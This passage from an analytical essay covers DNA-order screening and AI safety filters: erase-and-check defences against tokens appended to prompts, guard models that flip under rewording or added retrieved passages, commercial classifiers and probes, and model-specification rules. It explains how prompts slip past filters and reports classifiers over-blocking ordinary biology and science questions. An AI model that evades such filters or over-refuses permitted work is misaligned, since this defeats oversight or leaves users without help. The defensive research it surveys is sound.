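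Britain has guidance on screening but no legal duty to screen. The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets "baseline expectations" for suppliers, users and anyone who passes synthetic DNA on. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require biosecurity checks on sales of synthetic DNA, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt it before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

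### The cost of false alarms

Malicious orders are presumably very rare, so even accurate software will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will stop about 1,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. If a scientist needs an hour to clear each, the supplier must pay for 1,000 hours of skilled work, or about half a year of one person's time. A broader definition that flagged 3 per cent would triple that cost, and would be worth the money only if it caught a malicious order that the narrower one missed.

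Some of this work falls on customers and their institutions. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, says that the biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomes the new policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much in so little time. NIST's duties are subject to available funding, and a list that falls behind the science would flag harmless orders and miss dangerous ones.

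Customers can reduce the delay by sending evidence of their purpose with the order, which HHS encourages when they know they are ordering a sequence of concern. This works well for a laboratory that studies a listed virus every day. It does not help researchers who don't expect the software to flag a gene because it seems harmless, and they are the most likely to set off a false alarm.

### Secret criteria and fair notice

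A published list helps honest customers prepare their orders, but dishonest customers can read it too. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, includes secrecy among its aims for 2030. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call this "strategic ambiguity", meaning that policies and disclosures should leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain, which is harder if those customers can't tell what will delay an order.

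This kind of secrecy conflicts with the fair-notice half of the vagueness test, as Levmore's secret tax line would. But unlike Levmore's taxpayers, a DNA customer learns that an order has raised a concern before the supplier makes anything, and can still explain, change or withdraw the order.

The new American policy also separates the serious penalties from the uncertain part of the test. A university can lose its funding for buying from the wrong supplier, but it can easily check the list of approved suppliers that HHS will publish. The supplier must use a verified screening tool, which it can do without knowing all the tool's criteria. Both may be unsure whether a particular sequence is of concern, but a mistake about that leads to questions and a report rather than a prison sentence. In Kaplow's terms, this is a rule, because NIST settles its content before anyone places an order, even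 if the customer can't read all of it.

The other half of the vagueness test, that a law must constrain those who enforce it, is harder to satisfy when the criteria are secret. If a tool keeps flagging one laboratory's harmless work, the laboratory can't show that the criteria are wrong without seeing them. A report to the FBI may also do a scientist some harm even if it leads to no further action. NIST could reduce this problem without revealing the criteria by publishing how often each verified tool flags harmless test orders and by letting an independent expert hear complaints in confidence.

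Congress could not use secret criteria in the smallpox statute, because a person who faces 25 years in prison must be able to read the definition. The whole definition, including its awkward 85 per cent threshold, is therefore public.

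## Safety filters that also check altered versions of a prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called *erase-and-check*, which runs an ordinary safety filter on a prompt and on shorter versions of it. The procedure flags the prompt if the filter flags the whole text or any version with up to a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) removed. Software that screens DNA orders instead compares each one with sequences already known to be dangerous. A prompt filter could do something similar with known harmful requests, but people can phrase the same request in countless ways, and it is hard to say how close two phrasings are. Erase-and-check avoids this difficulty by comparing a prompt with shorter versions of itself.

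This procedure is a counterfactual clause written in code, because it covers every prompt that the filter would flag if a few added tokens were removed. It is more exact than most of the legal clauses, because its distance measure is the number of tokens removed and its margin ε is the largest number it will remove.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its novels and doesn't want it to give away the endings. The publisher's filter flags "Tell me how the novel ends" but misses the same request when two irrelevant words follow it. Assume that each word is one token, ε is 3, and the procedure removes words only from the end.

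| Words removed | Text the filter checks | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Tell me how the novel ends blue teapot | not flagged |
| 1 | Tell me how the novel ends blue | not flagged |
| 2 | Tell me how the novel ends | flagged |

The procedure stops at the third check and flags the original prompt. If the filter had flagged nothing, the procedure would have checked the prompt once more, with three words removed, and then let the original through.

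This comes with a certified guarantee, and the proof is short. Suppose the filter flags a prompt P, and someone adds k tokens to the end of it. If k is no more than ε, one of the versions checked is the longer prompt with exactly those k tokens removed. That version is P, which the filter flags, so the procedure flags the longer prompt as well. It makes no difference which tokens the person added or how they found them. Write F(x) = 1 if the filter flags a text x and 0 if it doesn't, and E(x) for the result of erase-and-check. Then

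E(P + a) ≥ F(P) for every addition a of at most ε tokens.

Averaging both sides of the inequality over a collection of harmful prompts shows that erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of the lengthened prompts as the filter catches of the originals. Testing the filter on unaltered prompts is therefore enough to certify the procedure. Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 2, a general language model that they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It flagged 92 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, so erase-and-check is certain to detect at least 92 per cent of them after any addition within the margin. Because Llama 2's answers vary from run to run, the inequality here applies to probabilities. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful prompts held back for testing.

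The guarantee depends on treating a prompt as harmful if even one of its versions is flagged. Randomised smoothing, a better-known technique, also checks many altered versions of an input but follows the majority. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote could certify only additions at most half as long, since a longer addition might leave most of the versions unflagged. They can use the stricter rule because people disguise harmful prompts as safe ones and have no reason to do the reverse.

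### What the guarantee leaves out

If a reader asks the chatbot "What happens in the last chapter?", the filter may or may not recognise the question. Erase-and-check guarantees nothing about it, because removing words from the question never produces a flagged prompt. The guarantee also doesn't cover additions longer than the margin, which is another case of boundary shift.

The procedure also gives no guarantee for harmful prompts that the filter misses, which were 8 per cent of the 520 tested with Llama 2. All 520 were explicit requests of at most 33 tokens. A filter that recognises 92 per cent of such requests might recognise far fewer long or subtle ones, which would lower the certified figure.

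Covering additions in more places takes much more computation. If the procedure removes only endings, it makes at most ε + 1 checks. If it can remove one unbroken block from anywhere in the prompt, it makes roughly ε times as many checks as the prompt has tokens. If it can remove any tokens at all, the number grows far faster. A prompt of 14 tokens, about the average in the tests, has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens missing, and one of 30 tokens has about 768,000.

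With DistilBERT as the filter, checking a prompt and its versions with up to two tokens removed took 0.32 seconds on average on a single A100 chip. This rose to 4.59 seconds for up to four tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. Few people would wait 28 seconds for a chatbot to start answering. Llama 2 is slower, and with it the team tested removing at most three tokens.

Kumar and colleagues also tried shortcuts, one of which checks only a random 30 per cent of the versions with shortened endings. It caught more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts that a program had lengthened by up to 20 tokens, taking less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. The exact original is among the versions checked only about 30 per cent of the time, so the filter must often have flagged a version that was close to the original. This result comes from experiments against one program, and the shortcut loses the guarantee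 that the full check provides.

### How false alarms add up

Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. Suppose the filter wrongly flags a harmless text with probability p, and its errors on different versions are independent. The chance that at least one of m checks raises a false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent per check, 20 checks wrongly flag about 2 per cent of safe prompts, and 1,000 checks wrongly flag about 63 per cent. 6,476 checks would wrongly flag nearly all of them.

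In the experiments this did not happen. With DistilBERT and up to six tokens missing, 119 of 120 safe prompts passed (99.2 per cent). If the errors had been independent, a 14-token prompt could pass that reliably only if the filter erred about once in 800,000 checks. The errors were probably strongly correlated, because versions of one prompt differ by only a few words and the filter tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If each check has an error rate of p, the chance that m checks wrongly block a safe prompt is between p, if the errors always coincide, and m times p, if they never do. When p is 0.1 per cent, that range is 0.1 to 2 per cent for 20 checks and 0.1 to 100 per cent for 1,000, so a developer has to measure the actual rate.

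Training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts, labelled as safe, also helped. The team told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short or incomplete to judge. When the procedure removed only endings, at least 97 per cent of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and at least 98 per cent with DistilBERT. Llama 2's results worsened faster when the procedure could remove a block from anywhere.

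These percentages probably make the method look better than it is, because the safe prompts, which ChatGPT wrote, are very safe. One asks about the life of Marie Curie. A harder case for the publisher's chatbot is "Tell me how the novel ends its first chapter". Removing the last three words leaves the forbidden request, so erase-and-check flags a harmless question even though the filter judged every version correctly. This is the invariance error that Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers, since the three extra words changed what the prompt meant. A better filter would not fix it, and the only fixes are a smaller margin or a second check of the whole prompt.

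### Training guard models to ignore rewording

Erase-and-check does not cover paraphrase, and a prompt has too many possible paraphrases for a filter to check them all. An alternative is to train the guard model to give the same verdict however a text is worded. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) first measured how far guard models were from doing this. They tested a larger and a smaller version of each of LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. The guards judged a language model's answers, not users' prompts.

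A guard gives each answer a safety score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as safe. In one example, a guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, so it labelled the first polite refusal safe and the second unsafe. A small language model wrote paraphrases of each answer in a large set, and the researchers counted a *flip* if at least one paraphrase received a different label from the original.

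Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers that a guard had confidently labelled safe flipped, compared with between 36 and 75 per cent of those it had confidently labelled unsafe, depending on the guard. The second range may be unreliable, because some of the percentages are round numbers (50, 60 and 75), which suggests that few answers fell into that group. The measure is also strict, because an answer counts as flipped if even one paraphrase changes its label. As with false alarms, more paraphrases mean more chances for this to happen.

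To make the guards more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos calculated one target score for each set of paraphrases and trained each guard to move every score in the set towards it. The average can be a poor target. Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Training towards their average, 0.53, would teach the guard to label all five safe, although it had labelled three of them unsafe. When a few high scores pulled the average up like this, Pinneri and Louizos used a lower target, such as the score a quarter of the way up the list, which here is 0.30. When a few low scores pulled it down, they used a higher one.

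The table gives the average flip rate, which counts confidently unsafe, uncertain and confidently safe answers equally. It also gives the guard's accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers.

| Guard model | Flip rate before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA Guard, larger | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard, smaller | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian, larger | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
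| Granite Guardian, smaller | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, larger | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, smaller | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Flips became much rarer, and accuracy rose slightly in five of the six guards. But a guard can be consistent without being accurate, since one that labelled everything safe would never flip. The smaller ShieldGemma ended up the most consistent on this measure even though it still got about half of its answers wrong. Training towards the plain average often reduced flips further than the method Pinneri and Louizos chose, but it made the guards less accurate.

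The guards' improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles. The researchers rewrote answers as Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which had appeared in training. Flips became rarer for confidently unsafe answers in all six guards. But flips for confidently safe answers, which are false alarms about harmless text, became more common in three guards, including the larger Granite Guardian, where they rose from 19 to 27 per cent.

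The experiment also relies on the paraphrases meaning the same as the originals, which was judged by the same small model that wrote them. In a comparison with human ratings, only 64 per cent of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar. Keeping only its most confident judgements raised this to 92 per cent, but discarded most of the true paraphrases. Some of the flips may therefore have been correct. One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different and more reasonable instruction. LLaMA Guard originally scored them 0.21 and 0.90. After training it scored them 0.12 and 0.44 and labelled both unsafe, which is more consistent but ignores an important difference between them.

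Pinneri and Louizos studied ordinary variation in wording and did not test whether the trained guards resist deliberate attempts to evade them. A lower flip rate on a sample of paraphrases also does not guarantee that a guard will give the same verdict on a new paraphrase.

Guards are also unstable in ways unrelated to wording. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on about 6,800 harmful questions, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The guards changed their label for about 11 per cent of the questions, and 72 per cent of those changes turned a right label into a wrong one. Asking the guards to reason for longer, or warning them about the extra passages, helped only a little.

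A named-alteration clause would suit this problem better than a general margin. The chatbot's own software attached the passages, so it can identify exactly where they begin and have the guard check the user's question without them. That takes one extra check, whereas erase-and-check would have to remove hundreds of tokens to reach the same text.

### Looking for a guarantee inside the model

A small change is harder to define for a sentence than for an image, because changing one word may leave the meaning intact or reverse it. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by measuring distance inside the classifier instead of in the text. A language model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. The researchers asked whether the classifier flags everything in the region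 where harmful prompts lie.

They trained three guard models, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, to detect toxic language. They then ran 10,000 toxic texts through each model and drew a box around the resulting points, which set a minimum and maximum value for each coordinate. The last step of each classifier multiplies the coordinates by fixed weights, adds them up, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, with higher totals giving higher scores. The lowest score in the box is therefore at the corner where each coordinate with a positive weight is at its minimum and each with a negative weight is at its maximum. If that corner scores above the threshold, every point in the box does too.

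For example, a classifier might have two coordinates with weights of 2 and −1. The first coordinate runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. The worst corner is (1, 2), with a total of 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 and a score of 0.5, so the box passes at a threshold of 0.48. If the second coordinate could reach 3, the worst total would be −1 and the score 0.27, and the box would fail. Real classifiers have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the calculation is the same and takes very little time.

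Every box failed for all three classifiers, even when the researchers replaced the single box with several smaller ones or lowered the threshold. All three classifiers had missed real toxic texts, scoring some of those used to draw the boxes at 0.07 or less. Without such misses, a failure could be harmless, since a box has corners where no real prompt lies. But a box that contains a missed text has to fail, which makes the result less surprising. A pass would have been informative, but the failures add little to an ordinary count of the classifier's errors.

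The boxes also described toxic language poorly. The one for Llama contained only 23 per cent of the 100 held-out toxic texts, although the Llama classifier flagged all of them. Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4 gives a reason to expect this difficulty, since a region that contained exactly the harmful prompts would already be a perfect classifier.

Kezins and colleagues therefore also tried a less strict description, fitting a bell-shaped probability distribution, or a mixture of several, to the toxic points. They then calculated the share of the distribution that lay above the threshold, which was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100 per cent, but its published accuracy scores imply that it then wrongly flagged 59 out of 100 harmless texts, up from 6. For GPT-2, a similar change raised the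 share to 98 per cent and false alarms from 25 to 83 out of 100.

These percentages describe a fitted curve, not prompts. Llama's 80 per cent may partly reflect a bad fit, because the researchers had to use a simplified curve for the larger model. The method also verifies only the last step of the classifier and cannot turn a failing point back into text. Nobody knows how far a small rewording moves a prompt's internal representation, so even a box that passed would not show which rewordings were safe to ignore. Erase-and-check's guarantee does apply to actual text, but only to text with a few tokens added.

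### Filters in commercial use

Companies that run language models for millions of people have mostly relied on testing instead of proof, and have watched costs closely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its *constitutional classifiers* on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs.

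*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which works in two stages. A *probe*, a very small classifier, reads the internal representations that the language model produces anyway while writing its answer. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. The paper compares four designs, all meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

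| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers (earlier design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 per cent to computation and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 figure was measured in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real queries, which makes the improvement closer to a third. The reduction in computation is much larger and less open to doubt. Testers found one serious weakness in over 1,700 hours of trying to defeat the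 final system.

The two-stage design also lets the first stage flag far more than a filter that refuses outright could. Erase-and-check flags a prompt if any one check does, so more checks mean more false alarms. In the newer system, an alarm from the probe only sends the exchange to the larger classifier. During a month of real traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the system refused 0.05 per cent of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those sent on. Erase-and-check could use a second stage in the same way. To keep a guarantee, the second filter would have to examine each shortened version that raised an alarm, and the guarantee would cover only prompts that both filters recognise as harmful. If the second filter checked only the full prompt, it would allow the question about the first chapter, but the guarantee would be lost.

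Other developers have also turned to probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's models, reports that probes outperformed language models used as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Developers can therefore check every exchange, but small error rates add up over a long session. If each exchange has an independent 0.05 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, an AI agent has about a 10 per cent chance of being interrupted over 200 exchanges. Because a single false flag can interrupt harmless work, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its alarm threshold by the share of whole sessions wrongly flagged.

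A low average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for harmless text that resembles forbidden text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes that detect instructions planted in material an AI model reads. A probe trained in the standard way flagged a median of 98 per cent of harmless look-alikes. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut this to 11 per cent, and the probe still caught nearly all the plain-text attacks. But in applications absent from the training data, the retrained probe stopped a median of 74 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 87 per cent for the standard probe.

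In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately accepted many more false alarms from the classifiers that guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons in Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This reasoning resembles Shrivastava and colleagues' result about moving the published line. If most ways past a classifier get a user only slightly beyond its edge, then with a wide margin the user reaches only requests that were harmless anyway. After someone reported a way past the classifiers, Anthropic added another that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests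 more often.

Outside tests showed that the margin lowered performance. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93 to 56 per cent with the safeguards on. The drop is far bigger than a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would suggest, because science questions are much closer to the forbidden subjects than ordinary conversation is.

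Anthropic reduces the harm of false alarms by passing blocked requests to a less capable model instead of simply refusing them. Users can also turn this switching off and reword the message themselves. Anthropic still charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model has answered, to make it more expensive to test the safeguards systematically. Honest users also pay when a false alarm blocks their request in this way, though Anthropic says false alarms are rarest in the categories where it charges.

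Anthropic has since narrowed some of the margins. It reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though the newer model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. The change was larger in biology, where Fable 5's safeguards at first blocked almost all questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out which harmless uses were allowed, consulted experts and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. This took two months, whereas the agencies behind the Volcker Rule needed nearly seven years for a similar correction. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked because the company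 could not reliably tell researchers' questions in those fields from dangerous ones.

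## Model specifications that ask for the spirit of a rule

The filters in Anthropic's systems check a conversation from outside the main language model. A developer can also write rules for the model itself to follow, so the model both applies the rules and is restrained by them. A *model specification* is a developer's written statement of how its AI models should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and the current one on 29 October 2026.

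OpenAI's current Model Spec is organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should work out what people want instead of following instructions word for word. The reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A request altered to fall just outside a rule is one of those situations, so this approach should help against minimal edits. But it also gives a language model much of the discretion that the Analogue Act gives a jury.

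### Hard rules and defaults

Every instruction a model receives has a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels in the version of October 2025:

- *root* rules, which come only from the Spec and which nobody can override in a conversation;
- *system* rules, which OpenAI can vary, for example for younger users;
- instructions from *developers*, the companies that build products on the model;
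- instructions from *users*;
- *guidelines*, which give way to a mere hint.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

Root and system rules are the hard rules. Most are prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophes, physical injury and lawbreaking. Nearly everything else is a default, which the model should follow unless someone asks for something different.

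Some defaults are easier to override than others. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override defaults about truthfulness and objectivity, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The model should therefore still give a balanced account to a user who seems to favour one side of a dispute, but it can give the best case for that side if the user asks for it. The two requests may differ by only a few words, but OpenAI wants the answer to depend on those words so that everyone can see why it changed.

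Small differences also matter when a user supplies a text and asks the model to change it. Under the 2025 versions of the Spec, a model should generally translate, correct or classify text that a user pastes in, even if it would not have written that text itself. The user already has the text, so changing it usually adds little risk. The exception does not cover a few kinds of content that remain forbidden, or a result so different from the original that it amounts to a new creation.

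Suppose a novelist pastes in a gruesome battle scene and asks the model to fix the spelling. This is a simple transformation. If she asks for the next scene in the same style, the model has to write something new, and the ordinary rules about gore apply. If she asks it to make the scene "more vivid", it is less clear whether those rules apply, because the exception for transformations states no margin for how much the result may differ from the original. The exception is an open similarity clause that uses the pasted text as its baseline and works in the user's favour.

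### Reading for letter and spirit

In its March account, OpenAI tells models to "prioritize the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions" when instructions conflict. OpenAI spelled this out in the October 2025 version, under which a model should disregard an instruction that conflicts with "either the letter or the implied intent" of a higher-authority one.

The word "either" makes the test one-sided, because the spirit of a rule can extend it but does not exempt a harmless request that its letter covers. Suppose the publisher from the previous section tells its chatbot not to describe a novel's last chapter, and a reader asks which characters are still alive when the book ends. The reader has not asked for a description of the chapter, but the answer would defeat the publisher's purpose, so the chatbot should decline. If the reader instead asks what colour the curtains are in the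 last chapter, the answer would spoil nothing, but the chatbot should still decline because answering would conflict with the letter of the instruction. Levmore described the same asymmetry in tax law.

Reading a rule for its spirit is closer to a purpose test than to a counterfactual clause, because the rule can cover a request that doesn't resemble anything it lists. But the October 2026 version includes two provisions that work like named-alteration clauses. According to Mowshowitz, one bars the model from getting round a prohibition by delegation or indirect action. An AI agent that isn't allowed to delete a file therefore must not ask a second agent to delete it. The baseline is the first agent deleting the file itself, and the difference to ignore is which agent does it.

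Under the other provision, which concerns simulations, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test or someone has described it as one, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Here the baseline is the same task in the real world. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the provision mentions only side effects, since an action's main effect could do just as much harm.

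Most of the clauses in earlier sections apply to people outside the organisation that wrote the rule, whereas both of these provisions cover the model's own behaviour. Arbital's article on the nearest unblocked strategy describes this situation.

OpenAI also limits how far a model may infer intent. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he might regret it, but it should not act as if he has already changed his mind. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. When an instruction is unclear, the model should ask or offer a safer alternative.

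Asking the user for clarification works well when the doubt is about what the user wants, but it helps less with a minimal edit, where the doubt is about what the rule's author would want. The publisher's chatbot can ask a reader to clarify a question, but it usually can't ask the publisher during the conversation whether the instruction was meant to cover that question.

### Why the Spec is more than a list of values

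OpenAI concluded that a capable model could not work everything out from an instruction such as "be helpful and safe". Intelligence helps most with questions that have right or wrong answers, as in mathematics, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one value against another. If that instruction were the only rule, the model would make every decision about what to refuse, and people outside the company would have no text to argue about.

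The March account also gives practical reasons for detail. A model has only the conversation to work from, which rarely includes the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere, so specific rules make its answers to similar prompts more consistent. Specific rules also help people tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or intended, and OpenAI can test its models against them. Some rules only make up for a model's weaknesses and can be dropped later. For example, OpenAI once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do so in training.

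OpenAI compares this to a written constitution, which needs case law because its authors cannot foresee every case. The comparison slightly flatters OpenAI, which writes both the constitution and the rulings. The company can at least revise them quickly. It had already updated the Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), about ten weeks before the October version.

The company wants its rules to be precise enough that a reader could take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader would recognise as clearly inside or outside the rules, apart from some borderline judgment calls. The Analogue Act would probably not meet this standard, because expert chemists can disagree about whether a drug falls under it.

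The Spec includes worked examples to help with borderline cases. Each is a short prompt, usually paired with one answer that follows the rules and one that breaks them. OpenAI prefers hard prompts near an important boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to consider the ethics of selling tobacco. The example shows that the model should not lecture users just because a legal product is harmful.

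Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 version is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations all support the same answer. These examples are easy to agree with but don't show the model what to do in hard cases. An official explaining the 250-gram drone limit would have the same problem if every drone used as an example weighed either 50 grams or two kilograms.

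### One rule drafted three ways

Suppose the publisher wants to keep the murderer's name secret in a detective novel of 20 chapters. The detective names the murderer in chapter 20. A large-print edition splits the first chapter in two, so chapter 20 of the original is chapter 21 there. A sequel opens with the murderer's trial. The publisher considers three drafts of an instruction to its chatbot:

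- *Fixed line:* "Do not describe anything in a chapter numbered 20."
- *Open similarity clause:* the fixed line, plus "or anything substantially similar".
- *Named-alteration clause:* the fixed line, plus "or in any chapter that would be numbered 20 but for a change of edition".

The table shows how a chatbot should respond to four requests if it follows each draft as written.

| The reader asks about | Fixed line | Open similarity clause | Named-alteration clause |
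|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 21 of the large-print edition | Answer | Decline | Decline |
| The opening scene of the sequel | Answer | Probably decline | Answer |
| Chapter 19, an uneventful train journey | Answer | Unclear | Answer |
| The detective's breakfast in chapter 20 | Decline | Decline | Decline |

Both clauses fix the problem with the large-print edition. The named-alteration clause does so more predictably, because applying it only requires knowing how the editions are numbered. But it misses the sequel, which the publisher did not anticipate. The open clause probably covers the sequel, but it leaves doubt about chapter 19, which has the same characters as the forbidden chapter and comes just before it. Models might differ on whether that is similar enough to decline.

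The breakfast question gets the same response under all three drafts. It is harmless, but the fixed line already covers it, and a clause that only extends a rule cannot remove cases that the original rule should not have covered.

A chatbot that followed the letter and spirit of the fixed line would do better than any of the three drafts on the first three requests. It would decline to discuss the large-print chapter and the sequel, because both reveal the murderer, but would describe the train journey. It would still refuse to discuss breakfast. This assumes it can work out the publisher's purpose from an instruction that mentions only a chapter number. The publisher could help by adding the reason, "because readers should not learn who the murderer is", or by making that reason the rule. But then the chatbot has to judge what gives the murderer away, which is easy for the trial and harder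 for a clue in chapter 7.

### Three evaluators and one Spec

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when written principles leave models room for interpretation, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which serving one value meant giving up some of the other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50 per cent on IT costs, with no caveats.

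Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). Disagreement on a request was the standard deviation of the scores for whichever value gave the larger figure. For example, if six answers scored 6 and six scored 2, the standard deviation would be 2, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

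That figure alone is weak evidence of how clear any one specification is, because the twelve models came from four companies that want different things from their models. The researchers therefore separately checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Spec. Three evaluators, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the complete Spec, a scenario and an answer, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The majority label determined whether the answer passed.

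| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five models passed | All five failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues take the last column as a sign of faults in the Spec. They reason that if five models respond in very different ways and every answer fails, perhaps no answer could have passed. In support, they read such cases and found principles that contradict each other. The inference is reasonable, but models from one company could also share a weakness from training, such as giving in to an insistent user.

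The evaluators often disagreed about the same answer. Any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time, but some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this with the same formula as the CAPA measure for comparing AI models. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The evaluators' kappa was 0.42, usually described as moderate. This implies that chance would have produced about 48 per cent agreement, since (0.70 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48) is about 0.42.

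This disagreement can greatly change a test's result. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models diverged most, all five failed 9.7 per cent of the time when a majority vote of the evaluators decided. For the same answers and the same Spec, the figure was 49.4 per cent when one evaluator's objection was enough to fail an answer.

These rates would be much lower in ordinary use, where most requests do not set two of a model's principles against each other. Zhang and colleagues built the scenarios to force such conflicts, then rewrote many of them so that the user leaned strongly towards one side. But minimal edits also produce unusual cases near the edge of a rule, so the hard scenarios are a better guide to them than the average conversation is. Much of the evaluators' disagreement arose because they interpreted the Spec's principles and wording differently, and it shows a drafter which passages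 need a clearer definition or another example.

### Checking against a written policy

The three evaluators worked like a filter that reads a written policy each time it runs. Unlike Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, such a filter needs no retraining when a rule changes, because the developer can edit the policy and apply the new version to the next request. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that classify text using any policy a developer gives them. The publisher could use such a filter to try all three of its drafts in an afternoon.

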